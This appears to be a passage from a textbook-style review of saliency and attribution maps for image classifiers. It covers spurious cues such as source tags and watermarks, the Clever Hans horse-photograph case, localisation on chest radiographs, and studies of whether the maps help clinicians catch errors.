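All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also gave false alarms for the normal network. On the dog photographs, the normal network's input gradient was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the cue was known. A saliency map shows locations, and blur is a property of a large area rather than an object in one place.

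The last row simulates a user who does not know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. The figures alone don't establish this, because most are low, so the two networks' maps looked fairly different. But networks trained with different seeds also produce different maps, and a user normally has only one network.

Their experiment with 200 participants is more direct. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible unwanted cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, and lists of the training images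 that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the reliant network, though participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating one point lower than the normal network's. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept scores rejected it.

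*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on unknown cues, and argues that some of the methods may be effective. But even if a method's explanations differ measurably between networks that rely on such a cue and normal networks, someone still has to recognise the difference without a normal network for comparison.

### The tag on the horse photographs

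The best-known success of attribution methods seems to contradict these results. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to two classifiers trained on a standard photograph collection. For some horse images, one classifier's relevance map concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

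The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design based on statistics of small image patches. The deep network's map instead marked the horse and rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the difference by cutting out the tag, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction but hardly affected the deep network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

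The conditions were unusually favourable. The tag was small, visible in the explained images and in a regular place, and anyone who saw it highlighted could easily tell it was irrelevant. The researchers could also compare the classifier with a second one and test their suspicion by editing photographs, whereas participants in the blinded experiment had only the explanations.

Even experienced readers can miss a cue that the maps contain. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the deep network's maps for all 20 classes without finding anything wrong. They then grouped the maps automatically by similarity and found that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make images square. The padding at the edges of aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the output.

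In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question whether a high attribution score on a tag, such as a watermark, shows that a network relies on it. They trained three groups of convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats in the first group's training images, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. The first group did rely on the watermark, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

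In all three groups, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average score per pixel. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this score, but whether the watermark had indicated the class in training or had been equally common in both classes explained only 2 to 3 per cent. When the experimenters reversed the encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, several methods gave the watermark a below-average score, although the networks were as accurate as before.

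These results do not prove that all the scores were unfaithful. A network may use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture underneath, even if the watermark carries no information about the class. The experiment also tested only one type of network and used absolute scores, which hide whether the watermark counted for "dog" or for "cat". But the results show that the map of the horse photograph was only initial evidence that the network relied on the tag, and that cutting and pasting the tag proved it.

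An attribution map can highlight the usual location of a cue even when the cue is absent from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that learned to rely on a marker in a fixed corner, and whose accuracy fell from 98 to 63 per cent without it. On images without the marker, the highest Grad-CAM score was still in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the input gradient. A network that relies on a cue in a fixed place can also respond to the cue's absence, and a reader of the map would then have to guess why an empty corner matters.

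### Chest radiographs

Medical images let researchers compare attributions with regions that experts have marked. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest radiograph classifiers. It measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every diseased pixel ranks above every non-diseased pixel. One baseline ignored the radiograph and used the average position of the disease in earlier images.

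| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average position of the disease | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the average position beat every saliency method except XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image. XRAI was also the most repeatable of these methods. Between two classifiers of the same design, its maps of collapsed lungs had an SSIM of 0.64, compared with 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the disease. But XRAI's maps stayed too similar when the classifier's weights were random, so some of its repeatability comes from the image rather than from what the classifier learned.

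If a classifier relies on something other than the disease, a poorly localised saliency map might warn of a wrong diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using 303,768 decisions for each of two networks, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at sites in California and Vietnam. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms.

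At the original hospital, the concentration of Grad-CAM attribution on the chest separated correct from false flags no better than chance for the convolutional network (AUC 0.48) and barely better for the vision transformer (0.52). The distance of the logit from the decision threshold, a measure of confidence, gave AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the Grad-CAM measure to an error detector based on confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Vietnam it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because concentrated maps there tended to accompany correct flags, while the detector had learned a slight association between concentrated maps and false flags.

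Concentration on the chest is a crude measure of an attribution map, because a map that marks the wrong lung would also score well. A radiologist might learn more from the same map. However, on a set of findings that radiologists had also located, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the marked area for 57.5 per cent of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with the transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for the radiologists.

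### Whether maps help clinicians

Clinicians often like saliency maps, but the maps do not necessarily improve their decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that ratings were generally favourable but effects were much weaker in the most rigorous studies. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5 per cent of cases when working alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. When an explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

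*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. With Grad-CAM maps, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent and read about 25 per cent faster. However, they had already read the same scans without the maps, so a second look could account for some or all of the gain. A fair test would randomise the order or give the maps to a separate group.

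Surgeons' opinions were less favourable in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where saliency maps had the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques compared. Some objected that the maps did not indicate confidence and emphasised obvious anatomy over the dangerous areas next to it. These ratings, like those of the students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues, measure whether people find a map sufficient or trustworthy, not whether they can use it to catch an error.

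### Failures of the method, the network and the reader

A disappointing map can be the fault of the attribution method, the network or the person reading it, and each problem needs a different remedy. The Fisher vector model's map of the horse photograph was correct but the model was flawed, so training images without the tag might have helped, while a smoother map would not. By contrast, the method was at fault when reversing the brightness encoding changed a watermark's score from high to low, because the method had multiplied slopes by pixel values that depend on an arbitrary scale.

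Editing the marked region and running the network again helps separate these cases. If the region should be irrelevant but the prediction changes, the network probably has a problem. If the prediction does not change, either the map marks the wrong place or other features carry the same information. Redundant features and unfamiliar-looking edits make the results harder to interpret, as they do in deletion tests.

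Readers can make mistakes even when neither the network nor the attribution method is at fault. The padding behind the aeroplane predictions was visible in maps that researchers had already inspected. Readers may also see support for a conclusion they already hold. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* measured the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and lesions outlined by experts, as a share of the total area the two covered. The average was 0.08, yet the paper treats the result as evidence that the maps align with clinically informative zones.
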